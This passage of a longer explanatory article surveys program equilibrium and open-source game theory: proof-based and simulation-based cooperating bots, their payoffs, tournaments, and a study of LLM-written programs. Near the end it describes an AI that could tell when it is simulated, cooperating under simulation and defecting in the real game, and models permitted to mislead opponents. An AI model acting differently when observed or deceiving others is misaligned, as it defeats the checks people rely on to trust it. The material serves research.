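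Barasz and colleagues' original solution looks more promising. Even with a budget, PrudentBot could run the cooperation test in PA and the DefectBot test in PA+1. PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, which gives a short proof that FairBot's search in PA fails against DefectBot, whatever FairBot's budget is. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, this PrudentBot should cooperate with FairBot and with itself once k is large enough. But the bounded consistency problem would return against a FairBot that also searched PA+1.

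## Grounded simulation: running the opponent's program and copying it

A program can predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code, without needing a proof. The simplest such program simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. This works against any opponent that decides without simulating anyone. As Oesterheld noted in the AXRP interview, it would also work if one player submitted this program first and the other player then chose a response. The second player would get 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and 1 by submitting one that defects.

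Two copies of this program never reach a decision, because each run has to wait for the next one to finish. Player 1's program runs player 2's program, which runs player 1's program again, and so on forever.

A time limit ends the chain of simulations but doesn't produce cooperation. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second and defects if it has no answer by then. When two BudgetBots meet, the real programs start their clocks before any of the simulated ones, so they run out of time first and both defect.

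### A small chance of cooperating outright

The ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld proposed in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), ends the chain by occasionally cooperating without running anything:

```
input: the opponent's source code
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program against this program
    copy the result
```

Suppose two players submit this program with ε = 0.05, and it cooperates outright whenever it draws a random number below 0.05. One run might go as follows:

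1. Player 1's program draws 0.62, so it runs player 2's program.
2. The simulated copy of player 2's program draws 0.31, so it runs player 1's program.
3. The simulated copy of player 1's program draws 0.02, so it cooperates outright.
4. The simulated copy of player 2's program copies this move, and player 1's real program then copies it too.

Player 2's real program runs its own chain of simulations, with different random numbers and probably a different length. But every chain ends with a program that cooperates outright, and all the others in the chain copy that move, so both players cooperate and get 3.

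Each program in the chain starts another simulation with probability 1 − ε, so the expected number of simulations is (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 0.05, the expected number is 19, and the chance of needing 100 or more is 0.6%. Filan thought it wasteful that a smaller ε means a longer wait for the same result, when two proof-based FairBots only have to find one proof. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the result without running the simulations.

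### When the program is an equilibrium

Suppose player 2 submits the ε-grounded FairBot, and player 1's program cooperates with it with probability p. Player 2's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so player 1 expects

G × [ε + (1 − ε)p] + 1 − p.

DefectBot has p = 0 and gets 1 + Gε, while a program that always cooperates gets G. Raising p by d subtracts d from player 1's payoff and adds G(1 − ε)d, so a higher p never lowers the payoff if ε is at most 1 − 1/G. For G = 3 this limit is two thirds, which also follows from the 1/G condition. Keeping ε within this limit therefore deters occasional as well as constant defection.

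This covers every program player 1 could submit, because a program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game and so cooperates equally often in both.

The players don't have to use the same ε. Oesterheld states the result for any two values between 0 and 2/3, provided that at least one is above 0. One player can therefore set ε to 0, which gives the simplest simulator. That program never stops against its own copy, but here the other player's program will end the chain of simulations.

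Ending the chain this way lets DefectBot exploit the program with probability ε. Cooperating with DefectBot lowers the program's payoff by 1, so the program averages 1 − ε, while DefectBot averages 1 + 3ε. At ε = 0.05, they average 0.95 and 1.15. The proof-based FairBot never takes this loss.

### Programs that act alike are treated alike

Only the opponent's behaviour matters for the ε-grounded FairBot, because it never compares texts or looks for a proof. The opponent can be a large neural network that nobody understands, as long as FairBot can run it. Cooper and colleagues consider this a practical advantage over proofs.

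The ε-grounded FairBot responds to a small difference in behaviour with a small change in its own. When ε = 0.05, it cooperates 95.25% of the time with an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. The opponent's average payoff is 2.91 and the ε-grounded FairBot's is 2.90, whereas the proof-based FairBot would always defect against this opponent. For each percentage point by which the opponent cooperates less, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates 0.95 points less, although a reduction of a third of a point would be enough to deter the opponent when G = 3.

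The program also always cooperates with CooperateBot, since every simulation of CooperateBot returns cooperation. It gets 3 where it could have got 4.

### Misread simulations

The equilibrium result assumes that a program always reads the simulated move correctly. The following calculation, which doesn't come from the published papers, drops that assumption. Suppose each program misreads a simulated move with probability η, taking cooperation for defection or the reverse. Let x be the probability that one ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with another. It cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it cooperates if the simulated opponent cooperates and it reads this correctly, or if the simulated opponent defects and it misreads this. So

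x = ε + (1 − ε)[(1 − η)x + η(1 − x)],

which gives

x = (ε + (1 − ε)η) / (1 − (1 − ε)(1 − 2η)).

With η = 0.01 and G = 3, the results are:

| ε | Expected simulations without noise | Cooperation between two copies | Payoff for each copy | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 67% | 2.34 | 1.06 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 86% | 2.72 | 1.18 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 96% | 2.93 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 99% | 2.98 | 2.52 |

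An error rate of 1% does so much damage at low ε because the programs pass errors on. If one program in the chain mistakes cooperation for defection, every program above it copies the defection unless another error reverses it. A higher ε shortens the chain and leaves fewer chances for error. But it also lets DefectBot earn more, so the players have less to lose by defecting.

With noise, two copies of the ε-grounded FairBot are also usually no longer an equilibrium. At ε = 0.05, CooperateBot gets 2.97 against the ε-grounded FairBot, while a copy gets only 2.72, because CooperateBot doesn't pass on errors. But a player who switches to CooperateBot gives the other player a reason to submit DefectBot. Hutter's learners moved away from the ε-grounded FairBot for much the same reason.

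The copies are an equilibrium only if (1 − ε)(1 − 2η) is exactly 1/G, which here requires ε to be about 0.66. Despite the noise, they then cooperate 99.5% of the time and get 2.99 each. But a player who submits DefectBot instead also gets 2.99, so the noise leaves nothing to deter defection.

### Playing a repeated game in simulation

The ε-grounded FairBot resembles tit-for-tat in a repeated game, since both start by cooperating and then copy the opponent. In the program game, the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. The programs get payoffs only for the last round, because the earlier rounds are simulated.

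Oesterheld generalises this to the ε-grounded π-bot. The programmer chooses an opening move, which the program plays with probability ε, and a rule π for responding to the simulated opponent's move. The programmer could, for example, make the response slightly more cooperative than the opponent's move, hoping to shift gradually towards cooperation. Any strategy for a repeated two-player game that depends only on the opponent's previous move can become a program this way.

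The program inherits properties of the strategy, including how far an opponent can exploit it. An opponent that always defects can exploit tit-for-tat only in the first round, and the ε-grounded FairBot only when FairBot cooperates without simulating its opponent.

Many strategies need more information than one previous move. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own previous move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it needs both players' previous moves. Grim trigger defects forever once the opponent has defected, so it needs the whole history. A π-bot would have to run several simulations to get this information, and each of those might start several more.

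### Why three players break the original design

The same problem arises with three players if each program simulates both of the others. Each program stops immediately with probability ε and otherwise starts two simulations, so the expected number of simulations at each level is 2(1 − ε) times the number at the previous level. If ε is below one half, the expected number grows with each level.

Let h be the probability that such a program ever stops. It stops immediately with probability ε, and otherwise only if both simulations stop, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For ε below one half, this gives h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, the program reaches a decision only about 5% of the time.

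Simulating one opponent is sometimes enough. In one three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cooperate, which gives everyone 1, or defect and keep 2. Cooper and colleagues show that it is an equilibrium, for ε up to one third, for each program to simulate one randomly chosen opponent and copy its move. This works because defecting punishes everyone, so the programs don't need to identify who defected first.

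This approach fails in a game where punishment must target a particular player. In one example, players 2 and 3 can each either cooperate, which gives every player a payoff of 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing, transfer 3 from player 2 to player 3, or transfer 3 from player 3 to player 2. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

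Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. Player 3 can reduce this gain by 3 by defecting too, and player 1 can reduce it by another 3 with a transfer. Both responses are needed to deter player 2, and a transfer in the wrong direction would reward the defector. But if player 1's program simulates player 2's and finds a defection, player 2's program may be punishing a defection it found by simulating player 3's, so player 1's program can't tell from this one simulated move which player started it.

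### Giving every simulation the same random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling when the simulations stop. In their correlated version of the π-bot, all the real programs receive the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and this count, T, is the number of earlier rounds it has to simulate.

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. The first number below 0.05 is the third, so T = 2, and each program does the following:

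1. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the list that starts with 0.02. They have no earlier rounds to simulate, so they play their opening moves.
2. It runs them all on the list that starts with 0.31. They have one earlier round to look at.
3. It applies its own rule to the moves from both rounds and plays the result.

All the simulations stop at 0.02, so they don't multiply forever. A program cannot detect whether it is being simulated, because a random list with the first numbers removed looks like any other random list.

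A program can now see every player's moves in every earlier round. It can play win-stay, lose-switch or grim trigger, and player 1 in the three-player example can see who defected first.

If all the players use the same ε, this matches a repeated game in which each round has a probability ε of being the last. A player's expected payoff is ε times the total that the corresponding strategy would earn in the repeated game. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem. For some ε, their programs can support every feasible payoff that gives each player strictly more than the other players can limit that player to. Because the players share random numbers, these include payoffs that require coordinated random choices, which Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover.

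If the programs run every simulation from scratch and at least two of them have an ε below one half, their expected running time is infinite, even though they are certain to stop. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse results, the expected time is finite and grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε.

### The coordination this requires

The match with a repeated game is exact only if the players use the same list and the same ε. If their values of ε differ slightly, the programs still stop, but their behavior is harder to work out. Oesterheld conceded on AXRP that the original design doesn't have this drawback. Filan pointed out that there are many public sources of random numbers and that it is not obvious which one independent authors would choose.

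The players could also create the list themselves. Each would put a random seed in their program, and the programs would combine the seeds and generate the list from the result. If everyone else picks a seed at random, no player can influence the combined seed. But a finite seed produces only finitely many lists, so there is a greatest possible T. A program with that T can't be in a simulation, so it could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make this too hard to exploit, but leave the question to future work.

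Programs may also have private random numbers that the others cannot predict. The correlated π-bots note when a simulated program uses its private numbers and can punish it for doing so. Filan thought program authors might not agree on such a rule, since a player could reasonably regard private random numbers as their own business. Oesterheld gave the example of choosing a password. With public random numbers, everyone could predict it, and the only protection would be to punish anyone who used it.

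### When every program has its own random numbers

Cooper and colleagues also study a version without a shared list. Each program uses its own list and gives shortened copies of it to the programs it simulates. The simulations still stop, and within one program's simulations everyone plays the same repeated game. But another program simulates a different game. In the simulations run by player 1's program, player 3 may have defected and player 2 may be helping to punish it, while in those run by player 2's real program, everyone has cooperated.

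This can make a joint punishment fail. In Cooper and colleagues' main example, three pirates share 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, they get 10 each.
- If one or two pirates defect and the rest cooperate, the defectors get 14 each and the others get nothing. If all three defect, only the first two get 14.
- If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a split that leaves everyone with 9, whatever the third does.
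- A pirate who is alone in hiring a lawyer pays 1 for it if nobody defects. If somebody defects, the lawyer has no effect.

With a shared list, the pirates can sustain full cooperation. If one defects, the other two both see it and hire lawyers, so the defector gets 9.

Without a shared list, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability ¾. The program bases this choice on a number far enough down its list that the choice stays the same in every round of one simulation. In each of the other two programs' simulations, pirate 1's program therefore defects in every round or in none. It defects in each simulation with probability at most ¾, independently of the other simulation and of whether pirate 1's real program defects.

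If they respond by hiring lawyers, there is a 9/16 chance that both do so, in which case pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 averages 13, for an overall average of 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 pirate 1 gets by cooperating, and Cooper and colleagues show that no mixture of the two responses would bring pirate 1's average down to 10.

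### When payoffs add up, shared numbers are unnecessary

In the pirates' game, one lawyer has no effect but two have a large one, so it matters whether both punishments occur in the same game. In games where the effects of the players' actions on payoffs add up, only the frequency of each punishment matters. Cooper and colleagues prove that in these games, the programs with private lists can support every feasible combination of payoffs in which each player gets strictly more than the others can hold them to.

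The three-player game with transfers is of this kind. Player 1 can punish whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 can defect once anyone has defected. A player gains 5 by defecting and loses 6 from the two punishments together. Each punisher sees the defection with probability at least 1 − ε, so defecting lowers the player's expected payoff if ε is less than 1/6.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 3 is also of this kind, so the programs can support uneven deals, such as one player always cooperating and the other cooperating 60% of the time. The second player's program can repeat a fixed cycle of three rounds of cooperation and two of defection. If ε is small, the real game is almost equally likely to fall at any point in the cycle, so the program cooperates about 60% of the time. The first player's program can check the second's moves against the cycle and punish any departure from it.

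The original π-bot has access to only one move and cannot distinguish an agreed defection from an unagreed one. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a trust game. Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then returns either $2 or $4. With the original π-bot, player 1 never sends the money in an equilibrium where player 2 randomises. The new version allows an equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns each amount about half the time.

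### What simulation cannot do without shared randomness

Other simulators can sometimes do better than this version. Suppose player 2 must return either nothing or $4 of the $6. Player 1's program could run player 2's program once in simulation and send the money only if the simulated program returned $4. If player 2's program kept everything with probability q, player 2 would average (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars, which is $2.25 at q = ¼, more than the $2 from always returning $4. But if player 1's program runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, player 2 averages (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is highest at q = 0, when player 2 always returns $4.

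Player 2 can therefore submit a program that always returns $4, and player 1's program will always send the money. Both simulations stop because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone. The π-bots with private lists cannot support this outcome.

Even so, no simulator can solve the pirates' problem. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use the others' code only by running it. They add some restrictions to keep the programs from comparing texts indirectly or deliberately running forever. The depth of such a program's simulations acts like the number of a round in a repeated game. If a program starts to defect at a certain depth, the others can detect this only by simulating at least one level deeper.

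Suppose the pirates did have an equilibrium with full cooperation:

1. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least ¾. Pirate 1 could switch to defecting whenever its program reaches depth t.
2. The others cannot deter this by defecting, since pirate 1 would still average at least ¾ × 14 = 10.5. They have to hire lawyers, and this works only if pirate 2's program reaches depth t + 1 with probability at least ¾.
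3. Pirate 2 could therefore defect from depth t + 1 onwards. By the same reasoning, deterring this requires pirate 1's program to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least ¾.
4. But t was the greatest depth that it reaches that often, so there is no such equilibrium.

Tennenholtz's programs can support this outcome by comparing texts, so simulation without shared randomness cannot reach every outcome that his folk theorem allows. Exactly which outcomes it can reach is still an open question, even for two players.

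### Making a simulator defect against CooperateBot

The simplest way to exploit CooperateBot is to check for it first. Oesterheld suggested in the AXRP interview that an ε-grounded FairBot could defect if its opponent is CooperateBot or never looks at the FairBot's code. He thought such checks were useful for winning a tournament but unsatisfying.

A simulator could also use PrudentBot's test by running the opponent against DefectBot. Suppose it cooperates outright with probability ε, as before, and otherwise runs this test. If the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, the simulator defects. If not, it copies the opponent's move against it. With ε = 0.05, this program averages 3.95 against CooperateBot. However, two copies cooperate with each other only about 51% of the time, because each sometimes cooperates outright in the other's test, which makes the other defect. If the program instead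 runs the test three times and defects only if the opponent cooperates every time, two copies cooperate 99.8% of the time. The extra runs are short because DefectBot doesn't simulate its opponent.

An opponent may recognise the test, though. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the example of a program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. A rival can defeat this program by running whichever opponent it faces with a blank as input. CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore their input, so they still produce a move, which the rival copies. The testing program cannot run a blank, so it produces an error and the rival defects. The rival passes the test by cooperating with CooperateBot, then gets 4 by defecting against the testing program.

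Oesterheld ideally wanted to know whether the program's own defection would make the opponent defect, but this is hard to test by simulation. Filan noted that running the opponent against a version of the program that defects would answer a different question, because the opponent would see different code. Oesterheld thought the original question would make more sense if programs could run each other but not read each other's code. One could then make every simulation of the program return defection and see what the opponent did.

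The forum post uses a similar edit but replaces the results with cooperation. Its program cooperates if the edited opponent can no longer defect. The ε-grounded FairBot passes this test immediately, without any nested simulations. But the testing program doesn't simulate its opponent, so the edit changes nothing in a copy of it, and two copies defect against each other.

### When simulation costs something

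Running another program takes time and money. If each simulation reduces an ε-grounded FairBot's payoff even slightly, a player facing one would do better with CooperateBot, which gets the full payoff of 3 because it doesn't simulate. The other player could then profit by defecting.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this problem in games where only one player can simulate the other. In one example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. For $7,000, Alice can simulate the AI and learn exactly what it will do.

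If Alice always simulated, the company would always cooperate, and she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. But if she always did that, the company would defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, the company defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the company blindly. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. It is still also an equilibrium for Alice to refuse to deal with the company.

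A lower fee makes the company defect less often. At a fee of $1,000, it would defect only 1% of the time. Alice doesn't simulate more often, because her rate of simulation has to keep the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the company doesn't pay the fee.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can benefit both players, when it takes few enough resources, in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. In other games it can harm both. For example, two people might consider starting a business and protecting the profits with a password that one of them chooses. If the other could simulate that choice and steal the money, the first would refuse.

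### When simulation reveals only probabilities

Alice's simulation predicted the AI's exact move, including the result of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that a simulation reveals only the probability of each move. In the paper's version of the game, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates, and Bob takes $100,000 from Alice if it defects. Simulation costs $2,000.

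If Bob's robot always cooperated, he could make it defect 1% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating. He could keep raising the defection rate until the robot cooperates only slightly more than 83.3% of the time. At 83.3%, Alice gains nothing on average by trusting it. Her gain is then too small to cover the $2,000 cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate. Without simulation Bob's robot would defect, so she refuses to deal with him. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never helps in games where the robot sees the other player's move before acting.

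Giving Alice the option to trust the robot partially can help, if the robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. In the paper's example, partial trust reduces the gains from cooperation to $10,000 each and Alice's possible loss to $25,000. Bob now has to keep the robot's rate of cooperation above about 88%, because below that Alice would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. This leaves her enough profit to make simulation worthwhile if it is cheap.

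Like Alice, the ε-grounded FairBot can't predict its opponent's random choices. Alice tolerates a small chance of defection because she does whatever is best for her once she knows the probabilities, whereas the program copies a sampled move even when this doesn't benefit it. With G = 3 and ε = 0.05, an opponent that cooperates 83.5% of the time gains an average of 0.165 from its own defections and loses an average of 0.47 from the program's.

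In both cases, as with proofs, the simulated program has to be the one that plays the real game. It must also be unable to tell when it is being simulated, which Kovařík and colleagues warned in 2023 might be hard to ensure as AI systems become more capable. A program that could tell would cooperate whenever an ε-grounded FairBot simulated it, defect in the real game and get 4 every time.

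## Different designs matched against each other

Two authors who both want cooperation may still choose different methods, such as proof search and simulation, in which case results about copies no longer apply. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld analyzed matches between five designs: the copy-only program, FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC. All except the copy-only program cooperate with one another, as long as PrudentBot's DefectBot test is not too strict.

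### CIMCIC

CIMCIC comes from Critch and colleagues. The name is short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

```
input: the opponent's source code
search for a proof that if this program cooperates, the opponent cooperates
if there is one:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. CIMCIC only has to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. This is a weaker requirement, because any proof that the opponent cooperates also proves the if-then statement, but the reverse doesn't hold. Nobody can exploit CIMCIC if its proof system is sound, because when it cooperates, the statement it has proved implies that its opponent also cooperates.

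CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, even though an if-then statement is also true when its first part is false. A proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove the if-then statement, and CIMCIC would then cooperate, making the proof's conclusion false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, and without one CIMCIC defects.

The direction of the conditional that a program tries to prove matters. On AXRP, Filan briefly considered a program that tries to prove "if my opponent cooperates, I cooperate", then dismissed it as silly. Such a program would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0, because it can easily prove that DefectBot does not cooperate, which makes the conditional true.

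Two exact copies of CIMCIC cooperate trivially, because each does whatever the other does. Two versions with different code cooperate by Löb's theorem, as two FairBots do.

### FairBot against a simulator

Let F be the statement that FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, and E the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate with FairBot. Oesterheld's proof has four steps:

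1. □E → F. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does.
2. F → E. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move, so if FairBot cooperates, it does too.
3. □E → E. This follows from steps 1 and 2.
4. E. This follows from step 3 by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of E and cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot copies that move, and both get 3. Oesterheld explains this by saying that playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself.

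CIMCIC looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate if CIMCIC does. This follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code, as in step 2, so the proof does not need Löb's theorem.

A program's random choices cause little difficulty for proofs in PA. Oesterheld treats the ε-grounded FairBot as a deterministic program that receives an infinite random string of zeros and ones. With ε = 1/16, for example, it cooperates outright if the first four digits are all 0, so the proofs only have to distinguish strings that start with four zeros from strings that don't.

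The note mostly ignores limits on proof length. If FairBot's budget is too small for it to find the proof, it defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only when it does so without simulating, which happens with probability ε. With ε = 0.05, FairBot's expected payoff is then 1.15 and the ε-grounded FairBot's is 0.95. The ε-grounded FairBot also has to run FairBot's entire proof search 95% of the time, so a programmer who chose simulation to avoid proofs may still need enough computing time for a proof search.

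Noise is a bigger problem. If the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes misreads the move it simulates, it is no longer certain to cooperate, so FairBot defects every time. The variant of FairBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q can tolerate some noise. The same four steps work for this variant as long as q is no higher than the rate at which two noisy simulators would cooperate with each other, which is about 86% when ε = 0.05 and the misreading rate is 1%.

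### How strict PrudentBot can be

The original PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that are certain to defect against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the test so that his PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This θ is not the threshold of a threshold program.

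The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes if θ ≤ 1 − ε. The rest of the argument is the same as for FairBot, and both programs cooperate. If θ is above 1 − ε, PrudentBot defects and the simulator cooperates only with probability ε. For ε = 0.05, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 therefore gets 3, while one with θ = 0.99 gets 1.15. (One proposition in the note puts the case θ = 1 − ε on the wrong side, but its proof and the main theorem both count it as cooperation.)

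Lowering θ does not make PrudentBot exploitable, because it still cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The only drawback is that it may miss a chance to exploit an opponent. With G = 3, the 1/G condition suggests setting θ to 1/3. PrudentBot then defects only when defecting is profitable, provided that the opponent would treat PrudentBot's defection as it would DefectBot's. It also cooperates with every ε-grounded FairBot whose ε is at most 2/3, which is the whole range in Oesterheld's equilibrium result.

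PrudentBot normally needs PA+1 for the DefectBot test, but PA is enough against the ε-grounded FairBot. This FairBot runs DefectBot instead of searching for a proof about it, so PrudentBot does not have to prove that such a search will fail.

This could help when PrudentBot has a proof budget. Critch and colleagues left such a PrudentBot as an open problem, since it is not known whether it can find a short enough proof that an opponent's search fails. A version with a suitable θ would not need such a proof against a simulator. It should cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot once its budget is large enough, by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, even if it defects against its own copies.

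PrudentBot also cooperates with CIMCIC. PA+1 can prove that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, so CIMCIC passes the DefectBot test. Each program then cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, as two FairBots do.

### The full set of pairs

The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column, with G = 3, ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.9.

| | Copy-only | FairBot | CIMCIC | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
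|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| CIMCIC | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 0.95 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues had shown that FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate, and Critch and colleagues had shown the same for FairBot and CIMCIC. Oesterheld's theorem covers every pair without the copy-only program, for any 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and any θ ≤ 1 − ε. All of these pairs are program equilibria, because no program can get more than 3 against any of the four.

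Different designs can also cooperate without being in equilibrium. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. It cannot prove this about the ε-grounded FairBot, which always has some chance of cooperating, so it cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot simulates CupodBot and copies its move, and both get 3. But the player using the ε-grounded FairBot could switch to the proof-based FairBot, which gets 4 against CupodBot if the proof system treats the two actions alike.

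Filan suggested on AXRP that a program could combine methods by looking for a proof first and simulating its opponent only if it found none. FairBot would cooperate with such a program, because the program cooperates whenever FairBot does. Simulation would let the program cooperate with opponents that are too complicated to prove anything about. But if it used the ε-grounded design, DefectBot could exploit it with probability ε.

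### Threshold programs against FairBot

Oesterheld's note does not cover threshold programs, and the following reasoning does not come from the published papers. Suppose FairBot can read the threshold program's code and knows how the signal works.

Without noise, the reading is calculated from the two programs in a fixed way. If it is low enough for the threshold program to cooperate, PA can prove this by working through the calculation, so FairBot cooperates too. If it is too high, both programs defect. Whether they cooperate therefore depends on what the signal measures.

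A program that searches for proofs shares little code with one that checks a number, so a signal that compares source code will show a large difference between them. Both programs defect and get 1.

FairBot and the threshold program could cooperate if the signal compared behaviour, such as how each program acts against its own copy. Both cooperate with their copies, so the reading would be 0 and both would get 3. But the copy-only program also cooperates with its copies, so its reading against the threshold program would be 0 too. The threshold program would then cooperate, while the copy-only program would defect and get 4.

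To prevent this, the signal has to depend on how the opponent treats the threshold program itself. Suppose the reading is 0 if the opponent cooperates in the current game and high otherwise. The threshold program then does whatever FairBot does, and the four-step proof shows that both cooperate. But this signal would fail between two threshold programs, because each reading would depend on the other, as with two simulators that never stop.

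Noise makes the match very uneven. Suppose the noise is between 0 and 1, the threshold is 1 and the measured difference is 0.1. The threshold program then cooperates 90% of the time. FairBot cannot prove that the threshold program will cooperate, so it always defects and gets 3.7 on average, while the threshold program gets 0.1. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 would instead cooperate 90.5% of the time, and both programs would get about 2.8.

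### The 2013 LessWrong tournament

Tournaments test programs whose authors have not agreed on a method. In 2013, Alex Mennen ran one on the forum LessWrong with 21 entries in the programming language Scheme. Each program played every other program once and had ten seconds to read the opponent's code and choose a move.

The three highest-scoring programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. This does not match Oesterheld's recollection of an early tournament whose winner fooled programs that searched for particular words.

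Chance had a large effect on the scores, because the programs played each match only once. One entrant later ran the tournament another 100 times. The averages, which selbram posted in *All of selbram's Comments + Replies*, produced a different winner:

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBot, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
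| selbram | Simulated its opponent, with an extra check on how the opponent used its code | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Chose at random, usually defecting | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, with equal chances | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, with equal chances | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three identical CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

Quinn's program took advantage of the time limit. A program that simulated it twice would run out of time and get nothing, while Quinn's still got the point for defecting. This lowered a rival's score without raising Quinn's. Players in a program game care only about their own payoffs, so they would have no reason to do this.

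Random programs caused simulators a different problem. As selbram explained, a random program can by chance look worth cooperating with in simulation and then defect in the real match. Random programs did well partly because few entrants had written programs that reliably cooperated with one another. Against an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 and G = 3, a program that cooperates 20% of the time gets 1.52, while one that always cooperates gets 3. selbram had expected many more programs that copied their opponents, and more mutual cooperation.

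The ε-grounded FairBot had not yet been published in 2013. Oesterheld's *Testing εGroundedFairBot in a Transparent Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* (2018) includes a version in Racket, a relative of Scheme, that can reproduce its own source code. A program needed this ability under the 2013 rules, which gave it only its opponent's code.

Filan took part in a later tournament on the prediction market Manifold, where entrants wrote short JavaScript programs. He told AXRP that many of the programs looked for text that signalled cooperation, and that this simple check was better than nothing when a program could do little computation. Each person could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit programs that helped one favourite and defected against all others, and then bet on the favourite. As in 2013, the contest rewarded something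 other than a high payoff in each match.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write the programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied this with models available at the time, first testing whether they could predict a program's behavior from its code. For each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models had to say whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot.

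The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had no comments or informative class names. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string reduced its accuracy only to 84%. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

This accuracy would be enough for cooperation if the errors were unrelated to the opponent's strategy. Suppose a program misjudges 12% of cooperative opponents and 12% of uncooperative ones. By Block and Levine's condition, with G = 3, it needs to recognise only about 41% of uncooperative opponents, and it recognises 88%. But an opponent can look for a program that the model misjudges and submit it. The test also counts a program as cooperative if it cooperates with CooperateBot, so the test does not show whether the program would punish a defector.

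Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs that played each other. Each match consisted of ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each match, each model could see its opponent's program and write a new one for the next. The new programs could also read each other's code while they ran. A series lasted ten matches, and the researchers ran ten series for each pairing.

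Each model had one of three instructions: maximise its score, maximise its score while being as cooperative as possible, or maximise its score with permission to mislead its opponents when it helped. The models also played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

Deceptive models gained little from being allowed to deceive and did not score much higher than their opponents. Cooperative models lost only moderately to the other two types, and all three types generally did best against cooperative models.

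The researchers used the average scores to calculate which type of model would spread in a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative models and a population of only deceptive models were both stable. In the Coin Game, the models told only to maximise their score took over.

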